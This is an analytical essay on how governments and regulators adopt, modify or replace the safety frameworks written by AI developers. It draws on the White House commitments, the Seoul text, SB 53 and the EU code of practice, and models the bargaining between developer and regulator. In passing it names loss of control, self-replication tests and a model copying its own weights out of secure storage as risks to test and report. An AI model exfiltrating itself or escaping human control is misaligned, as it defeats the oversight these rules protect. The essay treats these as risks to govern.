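# How regulators respond to safety frameworks proposed by AI developers

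## What developers' safety frameworks are and how a regulator can answer them

A safety framework is an AI developer's written policy for assessing severe risks from its most capable models and responding when a model reaches a risk threshold. These frameworks cover frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which laws often define by the computing power used to train them. METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

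Besides writing policies for their own use, developers draft bills, propose codes of practice and help to write technical standards. They send these to regulators, standards organisations, legislatures and governors with a veto, who can accept or refuse them. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advisers from over 30 countries and international organisations, found that most risk management in the industry was still voluntary, but that a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some of the practices into legal duties. An authority that does this starts from a text written by the companies it supervises.

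A framework covers a whole company. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, distinguish it from a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can fully follow its framework and still lack a good argument that the framework's thresholds are right. An authority that approves a framework has therefore approved a procedure but has not yet assessed any model.

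### The parts of a framework

A current example is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), released on 28 May 2026. It explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU AI Act.

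OpenAI begins with four risk domains: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A risk belongs on the list if it could lead to severe harm, which for OpenAI includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident.

Each domain has capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do at the point where the developer must take more care. OpenAI has three tiers for cyber offence. A tier 1 model gives roughly the help that public sources already give, or assists attacks of a known type. A tier 2 model removes the bottlenecks that keep small groups from scaling up, for instance by automating a whole attack against a reasonably well-defended target. A tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical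 systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when a user supplies only the goal.

To decide which tier a model belongs in, OpenAI evaluates it before release with tests that stand in for the real danger and have score levels fixed in advance. Some of these tests can help show that a model has not reached a new tier, but the opposite result does not prove that it has, so the company adds attacks by human experts, outside consultations and more expensive third-party tests. It then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. The company therefore has discretion in deciding whether a model has reached a tier, even though the tiers themselves are public and fixed beforehand.

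The safeguards depend on that finding. If the risk that remains after mitigation is above the level OpenAI has decided is acceptable, it does not release the model until it has added enough protection. Under the governance provisions, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the boards of the OpenAI Foundation (through a committee) and the Irish subsidiary provide oversight, and outside experts "may" take part.

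Finally, the developer may amend the framework without a regulator's consent. Any of several senior officers can propose a change, the legal department runs the process, and the boards oversee material changes. OpenAI publishes a log of material changes, with reasons, within 30 days.

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting development in eight, and provisions for updating the policy in all twelve. Companies do use these update provisions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them from 2026.

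Some of those revisions changed the substance. Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did. In its current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it separates what it plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. The policy also leaves room for a marginal-risk argument, which justifies going ahead by pointing to the risks that competitors' models already pose. Anthropic's chief executive and a designated officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a separate trust. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its older and broader Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*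 that the decision came after an unreleased model, Astra, neared the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. If a law requires a company to follow its own framework, the company's obligations may therefore change within months.

### Why developers write them and why authorities want them

Developers publish safety frameworks partly for internal reasons. Anthropic describes its public goals as a forcing function, because work on security or alignment needs several teams and some sacrifice, and tends to lose out to commercial deadlines unless the company has publicly committed to it. Cautious developers also have an interest in rules that bind everyone, since a developer that pauses alone to add safeguards may only hand the lead to whoever has the weakest ones. Anthropic writes that its recommendations would work best if third parties governed all the relevant developers, decided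 which of them must argue for the safety of their systems, and judged the arguments. Legislators can see in a framework what such rules might contain.

Outside pressure also led developers to adopt frameworks. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with one. OpenAI's May 2026 document is largely a compliance document, as the company itself says. Anthropic keeps its policy voluntary and uses separate documents to address legal requirements that go beyond it.

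Critics also see a commercial motive. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, a group that campaigns against monopoly, grants that many views on AI safety in the industry are sincere, but says the big American laboratories have little protection against cheaper rivals whose models anyone can download and run. A safety rule that burdens those rivals is worth money to a company that already complies. Such a rule can still serve the public, so the motive does not show that a given proposal is bad. However, an authority cannot judge how strict a proposal is by how sincere the people who wrote it are.

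*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an evidence dilemma that may explain why an authority would want such a text. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench the wrong measures, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 tries to resolve this dilemma by having the companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, design the practices and disclose their evidence, while public bodies verify the claims.

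*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest argument for this division of labour. It contrasts specific rules (test every model with this protocol) with high-level principles (frontier models should be safe and secure). Rules give certainty and are easy to enforce, but they quickly become outdated and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better but are harder to enforce. For frontier AI, the paper recommends starting mostly with principles, under close oversight, while governments urgently build up expertise, and then moving towards rules. It explicitly assumes that the risks are poorly understood, safety practices are new, developers are best placed to improve them, and regulators lack both expertise and access to information. It also assumes that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, which is why it recommends close oversight.

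Their most important assumption is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at setting detailed rules. That seems right for many industries but is less obvious for AI. An official judging whether OpenAI has set its second cyber tier in the right place needs much of the knowledge required to set it, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions may reasonably prefer more rules from the start. California has been moving that way. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom unveiled recommendations on 18 November 2026 that the state, "not companies themselves", set the baseline standards for all AI companies.

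### The possible responses

An authority adopts a proposal in outline when it keeps the proposal's structure and leaves the main choices, such as the risk thresholds, to the developer. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to describe how they define and assess the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" but sets no capability threshold of its own. The EU code also lets the companies that sign it define their own risk tiers, but requires that the tiers be measurable and that at least one lie beyond what the model has reached.

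In anticipatory modification, the developer, or a body drafting on the industry's behalf, changes a text before submitting it because it expects the approving body to refuse the original. In imposed modification, the approving body makes the change itself after receiving the text, either by rewriting passages or by interpreting them more narrowly than the drafter intended. In replacement, the approving body refuses the proposal and writes a different text.

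Three facts are usually enough to tell these apart.

| Response | Who wrote the structure? | Who sets the thresholds? | When did the text change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption in outline | The developer or its industry | The developer | Not in substance |
| Anticipatory modification | The developer or its industry | Mostly the developer, within limits it expects the authority to insist on | Before submission |
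| Imposed modification | The developer or its industry | The developer, except where the authority overrides it | After submission |
| Replacement | The authority | The authority, or a body it appoints | After refusal, when the authority starts afresh |

A regulator may respond differently to different parts of a framework. A legislature could keep the sequence of risk domains, thresholds, evaluations and safeguards but set its own thresholds. It would then have adopted the structure and replaced the thresholds, and reporting both is more accurate than choosing one category. A regulator can also respond to a framework that no developer formally submitted to it. METR prints passages of SB 53 and the EU code next to the companies' policies, and they are plainly similar, although California's legislature wrote its own statute.

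Whether a text is binding is a separate question from who decided what it says. An authority can welcome a text, and perhaps have companies sign it at a ceremony, but keep it voluntary by attaching no penalty to a breach. A voluntary text may be the developers' own, unchanged, or one that officials completely rewrote. An official endorsement therefore doesn't show who made the choices in a text or what happens to a company that ignores them.

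### A model of proposal and refusal

Political scientists have a simple model of this kind of encounter. Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Referenda, and the Status Quo* (1978) describes an official, known as the agenda-setter, who alone can propose a budget to voters. The voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fixed fallback budget applies. The worse the fallback is for the voters, the further the agenda-setter can move the budget from what they want and still win the vote.

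Put a developer in the official's place and a regulator in the voters', and let a scale from 0 to 10 measure how strict a rule is. The developer prefers 3 and the regulator 7. Each is worse off by one unit for every point that the outcome lies away from its preference. The regulator can refuse the proposal and write its own rule at exactly 7, but doing so costs it *c* units, in staff time, delay, political trouble and the risk of getting a technical matter wrong. It therefore accepts a proposal *x* whenever the distance is no greater than the cost:

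|7 − *x*| ≤ *c*

A developer that knows *c* proposes the acceptable rule closest to its own preference. It proposes 3 if 3 is acceptable, and 7 − *c* otherwise.

Suppose that writing a rule is burdensome for the regulator, with *c* = 5. The regulator dislikes the developer's proposal of 3, which is four points from what it wants, but accepts it because writing its own rule would be a burden of five points. The result is adoption in outline. Now suppose that *c* is 2. The regulator would reject a proposal of 3, so the developer, knowing this, offers 5, and the regulator accepts it unchanged. This is anticipatory modification, because the regulator's ability to write a rule has moved the text by two points even though it never writes one.

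If the developer misjudges the regulator and offers 4, the regulator refuses, because the offer is three points from its preference and writing its own rule is only as bad for it as a distance of two. The regulator then imposes 7, which leaves the developer four points from its own preference, when an offer of 5 would have left it two points away. The regulator is equally well off in either case, since accepting 5 would also have left it two points from its preference.

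If a regulator cannot write its own rule, because it lacks the power or the legislature is deadlocked, the fallback is the status quo. When the status quo is no rule at all, a 0 on the scale, refusing the developer's framework leaves the regulator seven points from what it wants, so it will gladly accept the developer's 3.

A developer that knows *c* is never refused, because it can offer 7 − *c*, which is always acceptable and at least as close to the developer's preference as the 7 that would follow a refusal. If an authority does refuse a proposal, something outside this simple model must have happened.

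The developer may have reasonably misjudged *c*. Suppose it believes that *c* is either 2 or 3. An offer of 5 is safe and leaves it two points from its preference. An offer of 4 leaves it one point away if *c* is 3, but four points away if *c* is 2, because the regulator then refuses. If the chance that *c* is 3 is greater than two in three, offering 4 is better on average, even though it will sometimes be refused. A refusal alone is therefore weak evidence that the developer was incompetent.

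Disagreement within the industry can have the same effect. Companies that must agree on a joint text may disagree about *c*, and the most optimistic member can block a concession that the others think necessary. A company may also want the refusal because it prefers the regulator's terms to a compromise. If its preference is 6.5, perhaps because it already has costly safeguards that its rivals lack, it does better under the regulator's 7 than under a compromise at 5.

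A developer may also propose a framework it expects the regulator to reject, because the proposal can still delay a rule by months, shape public debate, or serve later as evidence of good faith.

The model has only one dimension, while real proposals have many. For example, Anthropic shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress in 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require outside evaluators to report certain imminent risks to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours, which is fairly strict. It would also override some state laws and let the government halt a model only through a federal judge, which is lenient compared with letting an agency issue the order itself. A single number can't represent this mix of strict and lenient terms, and an authority may accept one set and refuse the other.

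The model also has only one proposer, whereas Baker Botts notes that Anthropic's draft is one of several competing proposals before Congress. An authority that already has a usable rival draft at 7 no longer has to write one, so its *c* falls and the developer has to offer more. The capacity-building that Schuett and colleagues recommend would also lower *c*.

The basic version also ends at acceptance and leaves out enforcement. A rule accepted at 5 can drift to 4 if the developer may amend its framework, or to 6 if the regulator reads it strictly. The regulator can only accept or reject a proposal in the basic version, but the power to impose changes is easy to add. If the regulator can amend a proposal up to 7 at a cost of 1, that less costly option takes the place of *c*, and a well-informed developer offers 6.

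### Why anticipation is hard to observe

In the earlier case where *c* is 2, an outsider sees a developer propose 5 and a regulator accept it. The outsider would see the same thing if the developer had preferred 5 from the start and given up nothing, even though the regulator's power changed the rule only in the first case. Anyone who counts only open refusals and amendments will therefore conclude that regulators with a credible threat have little influence, when in the model they have so much that they seldom need to refuse.

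Separating the two cases requires evidence of what the developer would have written without the threat. Successive drafts are the most useful evidence because they show what changed and when, but they don't show why. Anthropic's framework went through nine versions, and the company attributed the largest recent change, its retreat from unconditional commitments, to worry about competitors rather than to such a threat. A revision counts as anticipatory only if it both follows some sign that the authority would have refused the earlier text and moves towards what the authority wanted.

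Letters to legislators and submissions to consultations help establish the starting point, but they are also part of a negotiation. A developer that prefers 3 may write a letter asking for 2, so that its later offer of 5 looks like a larger concession than it was.

That leaves the reasons that drafters give, which are most useful when they go against the drafter's interest or when a second document supports them. OpenAI's two frameworks allow a rare comparison. The Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach, and in METR's summary of the 2025 version it covers biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. In the May 2026 framework, which it wrote to meet legal requirements, OpenAI adds harmful manipulation, but says that its approach to this domain is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing before. OpenAI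 probably added the domain because the rules required it. This comparison is possible because OpenAI was complying with existing rules and had also published its own approach, whereas a developer that anticipates rules usually doesn't publish the version it would have preferred.

Anthropic's draft bill borrows language from California's recent AI laws, Baker Botts reports. Perhaps Anthropic chose words that one legislature had already passed because it expected another to reject anything weaker. It may equally have wanted a single set of duties to comply with, or have thought the wording good. An earlier draft, or a letter from a congressional office between two drafts, would help show which explanation is right.

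## The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024

### The White House promises and Executive Order 14110

In July 2023, two months before Anthropic published the first safety framework, President Joe Biden's administration obtained voluntary commitments from seven companies. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

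The companies made eight promises, which the White House published as *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Each company would red-team its models, meaning that its own staff and outside experts would attack them to find dangerous behaviour. It would share information about risks with governments and other companies, guard unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four promises were to develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what new models can and cannot do, research societal risks such as bias, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

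The commitments left nearly every decision to the companies. They had to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, but they did not have to hold the model back, whatever the results. Promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. The White House called the commitments a first step towards binding obligations, and the companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force.

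Three months later, Biden made part of the first promise mandatory with Executive Order 14110. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023). The initial threshold was 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Developers would have to report their training plans, how they protected the weights and how their models performed in red-teaming. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had 270 days to write guidelines for those tests. Until it published them, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on a few subjects, including biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and self-replication.

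The government took a practice the companies had already promised and added a reporting duty and its own test guidelines, which makes this a mild case of imposed modification. At least until NIST issued its guidelines, a company that had run no tests had no results to report. The reporting provisions also gave no official the power to stop a release.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Commerce had proposed a rule on the reporting duty the previous September but never issued a final one, according to *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next* by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group. The US AI Safety Institute, a testing body inside NIST, survived the revocation because Commerce had created it under older powers. It is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. State legislators often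 drew on the order's computing threshold when they defined which models their bills covered, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

The companies' voluntary promises outlasted the binding executive order that Biden built on them, because a new president could cancel the order with a signature and the promises did not depend on it. Sixteen companies had made the promises by then, and under their own terms the promises still applied because no federal regulation had replaced them. Americans for Responsible Innovation was unsure whether the companies would keep them.

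### From Anthropic's policy to the Seoul text

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels in a framework that took effect on 19 September 2023, and set safeguards for each level. The levels were loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A level 3 model would either substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with search engines and textbooks, or reach a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that test for early signs of self-replication. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever its safeguards fell behind its models.

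Anthropic's framework drew on METR's idea, which the company acknowledged, and on the policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States. Its security measures for level 2 repeat the White House promise almost word for word, including the rule limiting access to the weights to people "whose job function requires it". The framework therefore already contained government-sponsored promises when governments began to borrow from it.

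Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, UK Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta did so on 27 October, as the UK government announced in *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day, the government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to nine safety processes. Six of the nine came from promises companies had made to the White House, and officials added misuse monitoring and controls on training data.

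The remaining process, first on the list, is "responsible capability scaling". Under it, as under Anthropic's policy, a developer sets risk thresholds in advance, attaches safeguards to each and prepares to pause if the safeguards are not ready. Anthropic replied to the British request with *Responsible Capability Scaling*, in which it welcomed the government's support and said it would like all frontier developers to adopt such policies.

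The government called its guide a potential menu and stressed that it was not policy that companies must enact. Some of its suggestions were demanding, though. Officials suggested thresholds specific enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached one. They also suggested that a developer inform the government when a model reached a threshold, and again before release, after adding safeguards and reassessing the risk.

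At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the companies signed a common text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Its preamble repeats the eight White House promises as current best practice but omits their references to bias, discrimination and privacy. Most of the eight numbered commitments that follow have a counterpart in Anthropic's policy.

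| Element | Anthropic's policy, September 2023 | Seoul commitments, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Catastrophes, for example thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | "Severe risks", with no figure |
| Assessment | Anthropic tests for warning signs of the next level during training | Companies assess models before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
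| Thresholds | Anthropic defines level 3 and promises to define level 4 before it first trains a level 3 model | Each company sets its own, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and explains its choice |
| Safeguards | Specific measures for each level, such as security that non-state attackers are unlikely to defeat | Each company explains how it will choose and apply its safeguards |
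| Stopping rule | Anthropic pauses training or delays release if its safeguards are not ready | Companies do not develop or release a model if no safeguards can keep its risk below the threshold |
| Changes | Anthropic follows a formal update process | Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons |
| Outside scrutiny | Outside experts help to design the tests | Companies report publicly on implementation, share further detail with governments "as appropriate", and explain what role outsiders have, if any |

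In the Seoul text, the governments kept the sequence of assessment, thresholds and safeguards, along with the stopping rule. Most of what they added concerns a company's dealings with other people. It must publish a framework by the next summit, explain its thresholds and say who else is involved in assessing the risks. The governments left out the specific content of Anthropic's levels, which sixteen companies with very different products would have struggled to agree on. The text is a clear case of governments adopting a developer's framework in outline. OpenAI's Anna Makanju described it in much the same way in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, welcoming it as a step towards wider use of practices like her company's Preparedness Framework.

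In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from the baseline against which it measured risk, because a rival's dangerous model would not make Anthropic's own acceptable. The Seoul text has no such exclusion, an omission that became more important later. The text also lets companies define thresholds by "estimates of risk", among other things. A company could probably write a marginal-risk clause into its framework without breaking the commitments.

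The British suggestions of October 2023 were also weakened. The test of whether different observers would agree became a statement that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and the two notices to government became a general promise by the companies to share information. CSIS thinks the text probably reflects negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit. The governments had good reason to give way because they had no rule to impose if the companies refused. It is unclear whether the companies demanded the softer wording or officials offered it because they expected objections.

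### Who published a framework

An earlier edition of METR's *Common Elements*, written after the Seoul summit, reported that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had detailed frameworks. Signatories of the Seoul commitments had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish theirs, and four more companies joined the original sixteen.

METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, shows that eleven of the twenty companies had published a framework by early 2025, if xAI's draft counts. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. The other seven (01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, NVIDIA, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu) had published nothing. The rise from three to eleven suggests that the deadline worked, although some of these companies might have written a framework anyway.

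After the summit, progress nearly stopped. NVIDIA published a framework, which brought METR's count to twelve in March 2025, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) still lists twelve. Ten months after the deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had no framework for severe risks, and the commitments contain no penalty for that.

Governments' interest had also shifted. At Seoul, they had agreed to develop proposals on shared risk thresholds with companies and academics for discussion before Paris, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. But the Montreal AI Ethics Institute observed more rhetoric at Paris about AI's benefits than about its risks, and companies still set their own thresholds.

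Whether a company follows its framework is also a much stronger test than whether it publishes one, but the Seoul text makes the stronger test hard to apply. When Anthropic retreated from its unconditional commitments in 2026, it publicly explained why, as the signatories had agreed to do if their approach changed. Critics can argue that the retreat was wrong, but they would have trouble showing that it broke the agreement.

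### Britain's promised bill

Four large developers had voluntarily agreed at Bletchley to open their models to government testing before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, three of them had not yet given the promised access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited in *AI Seoul Summit*. When Computer Weekly asked the responsible British department when it would push for mandatory commitments, the department answered that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

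The Labour Party won the general election that July. It had promised in its manifesto to introduce binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and in November 2024 Peter Kyle, the new Technology Secretary, said that the government would legislate within a year to make the companies' voluntary agreements binding. The government has not introduced such a bill, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 lists none. A week after that update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

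Nothing since then suggests a change of course. In its review of that September, the legal briefings site Mondaq described a new government toolkit that helps public bodies manage AI risks, and took it as a sign that policymakers still prefer practical tools to prescriptive rules. Chi Onwurah, an MP, introduced a bill about AI on 9 September, but it concerns digital replicas of real people.

Labour had a large majority in the House of Commons, so it could have passed a law on frontier models. Under the earlier model, the absence of a bill could mean either that ministers came to see writing the rule as too burdensome, or that they came to want a rule closer to what the companies already offered.

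### Should the commitments have stayed voluntary?

The best argument for a voluntary agreement is that it can cover companies that no single legislature governs. The Seoul signatories include companies from the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. But that reach is worth less if companies don't keep their promises. When the British government announced the agreement, it singled out Zhipu, from China, and the Technology Innovation Institute, from the Emirates, and both were among the signatories without a framework.

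Supporters also argue that the science is immature. The UK government warned in 2023 that some measures in its own guide might prove infeasible or undesirable, and a company can drop a bad voluntary measure faster than a parliament can repeal a bad law. CSIS adds that companies may favour a light framework because they want room to fit their decisions to their products and business models, not necessarily because they want less safety.

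Many who welcomed the Seoul text saw it as preparation for law. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said it helped to lay the foundation for domestic regulation, and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany it. Events in the United States partly support this view, since CSIS found that state bills close to industry practice became law while the most burdensome ones failed. The same argument counts against Britain's present position, because it has been preparing for more than two years without producing a bill.

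Opponents of the voluntary approach can point to which promises the companies kept. Publishing a framework takes fairly little effort, and twelve companies published one. Giving a government early access to an unreleased model takes more time and puts confidentiality at risk, and at first only one of four developers seems to have done it, though a single press report is weak evidence. By mid-2026, five American developers had agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, according to CSIS, so companies will evidently accept demanding commitments in some circumstances. But an authority that relies on a voluntary agreement has no legal remedy when a company stops cooperating, and this includes the White House Accord that six companies signed in September 2026.

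## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

### What the AI Act requires and what a code is for

The EU's code of practice is voluntary, like the Seoul commitments, but a developer that refuses to sign it must still obey the EU AI Act. Article 53 of the Act applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Such a model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*, providers must document the model, publish a summary of the content used to train it, and keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law.

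Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's executive order. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), providers must test these models (including by attacking them to find weaknesses), assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware against cyberattacks.

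The Act leaves open how much testing is enough and how much risk is acceptable. A code of practice is supposed to answer such questions. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 56 Codes of Practice* reprints the article that governs these codes. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, arranges the drafting. The AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then assess whether the code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and publish the result.

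If the code is approved, a provider can use it to show compliance. The European Commission promises in its *General FAQ* to focus its enforcement for signatories on whether they adhere to the code. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance in another way, such as a "gap analysis" comparing its own measures with the code's. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models.

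*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) states that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Once a harmonised standard exists, however, those who follow it will have a presumption of conformity, which means they will be legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

The Act as passed in 2024 gave the Commission two further powers. It could approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. It could also write common rules itself if no code was finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged the code inadequate. Both powers require the examination procedure, in which a committee of member states votes on the Commission's draft. The Commission has apparently not used the first power, since Arab 48 still described the code as voluntary in October 2026. The second power provided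 a deadline for the drafting and a fallback if it failed, and the British government had neither at Bletchley or Seoul.

### Who held the pen

The Commission chose independent experts to write the code, as the European Parliament's research service notes in a briefing, EPRS (2025). Thirteen experts worked in four groups, and nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia entry. Three of the groups wrote the Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the risk assessment group, Yoshua Bengio the technical safeguards group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, the governance group. Markus Anderljung, who had co-written *From Principles to Rules*, was one of the vice-chairs.

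Developers commented on drafts alongside everyone else, and the AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. They did not submit their own proposal, but the drafters had access to their published frameworks throughout, and the chapter borrows a lot from those frameworks.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), the experts published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. They missed the Act's 2 May deadline by more than two months and finished 23 days before the Commission could have started writing its own rules.

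The code had to satisfy both the AI Office, which could find it inadequate, and the companies, which could decline to sign it. On the earlier scale of strictness, the developer prefers 3 and the regulator 7. Suppose that having to write common rules is as bad for the regulator as a code 2 points below its preference. It will then accept a code at 5 or stricter. Suppose also that proving compliance on its own, under closer scrutiny, is as bad for the developer as a rule at 7. The developer will then sign anything up to 7. Both sides would accept any code between 5 and 7, so the threat of refusal doesn't determine where in that range the code ends up. The drafters decide that, which helps to explain why people argued so much about who could talk to them.

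### How four provisions took shape

The drafters shortened the list of risks that every signatory must assess. In November 2024 it had six: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automation of AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The final chapter lists four, the same four domains as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*. It includes automated AI research as one way people might lose control of a model.

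The March 2025 draft removed discrimination from the compulsory list of risks and placed it, with other threats to fundamental rights, among additional risks that companies might consider. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that the draft made assessing these risks voluntary. The legal case for the shorter list rests on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires a risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Discrimination may not meet this requirement, because far less advanced software can also discriminate, for example against job applicants.

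The final text partly meets the critics' objection. Signatories must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and the examples include discrimination and privacy. However, each company decides whether any of these is a systemic risk of its own model, but must assess the four named risks in every case.

The first draft called for sufficient independent expert testing before release, to make the risk assessment more accurate and give outsiders some confidence in it. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, objected in March 2025 that the external risk assessments were burdensome. The final text still requires qualified outsiders to evaluate a model unless it is similarly safe to one that has already passed, or the company has looked for evaluators and failed to appoint any. The chapter's example of an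 adequate search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days.

The exception for companies that fail to find a qualified evaluator could cover many cases, because few organisations can test a frontier model for biological risks and the company itself decides which applicants qualify. Such a company may still release the model, but it must explain its use of the exception to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The drafters also added protections that evaluators would have struggled to negotiate individually: at least 20 business days for most evaluations, access to a version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate, and, for those who study a model after release, a promise of no legal retaliation if they follow certain rules.

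Article 55 of the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the chapter turns this into specific deadlines. A company has two days to report after it learns that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Three of these deadlines match those that Article 73 sets for high-risk AI systems, such as software used in hiring. The drafters probably took them from there and added the five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches. That limit also covers a model that copies its own weights out of secure storage.

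The company must then update its report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and deliver a final report within 60 days after that. The chapter also states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies less reluctant to report.

The drafters mostly left companies to define their own risk tiers. A signatory must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests are weak or attackers get around safeguards, and estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. But no official has set a numerical threshold for unacceptable risk, so two companies could set different thresholds and both comply.

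### What the companies supplied and what the drafters added

The companies supplied most of the procedure, either in their own frameworks or through the Seoul text that grew out of them. The drafters' additions mainly concern evidence.

| Element | Already in company frameworks or the Seoul text | Added in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Companies set tiers and attach safeguards to them | Measurable tiers, safety margins and forecasts |
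| Decision to go ahead | Companies stop if they cannot keep the risk below the threshold | A detailed justification to the AI Office, including the conditions under which it would no longer hold |
| Security | Anthropic aimed in 2023 to defeat most non-state attackers | A definition of such attackers: about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million |
| Outside evaluators | Companies explain what role outsiders have, if any | A duty to use them, with two exceptions |
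| Incidents | Companies share information about risks | Deadlines of two to fifteen days |
| Revision | Companies may change their approach if they publish their reasons | A yearly review, and every new version to the AI Office within five business days |

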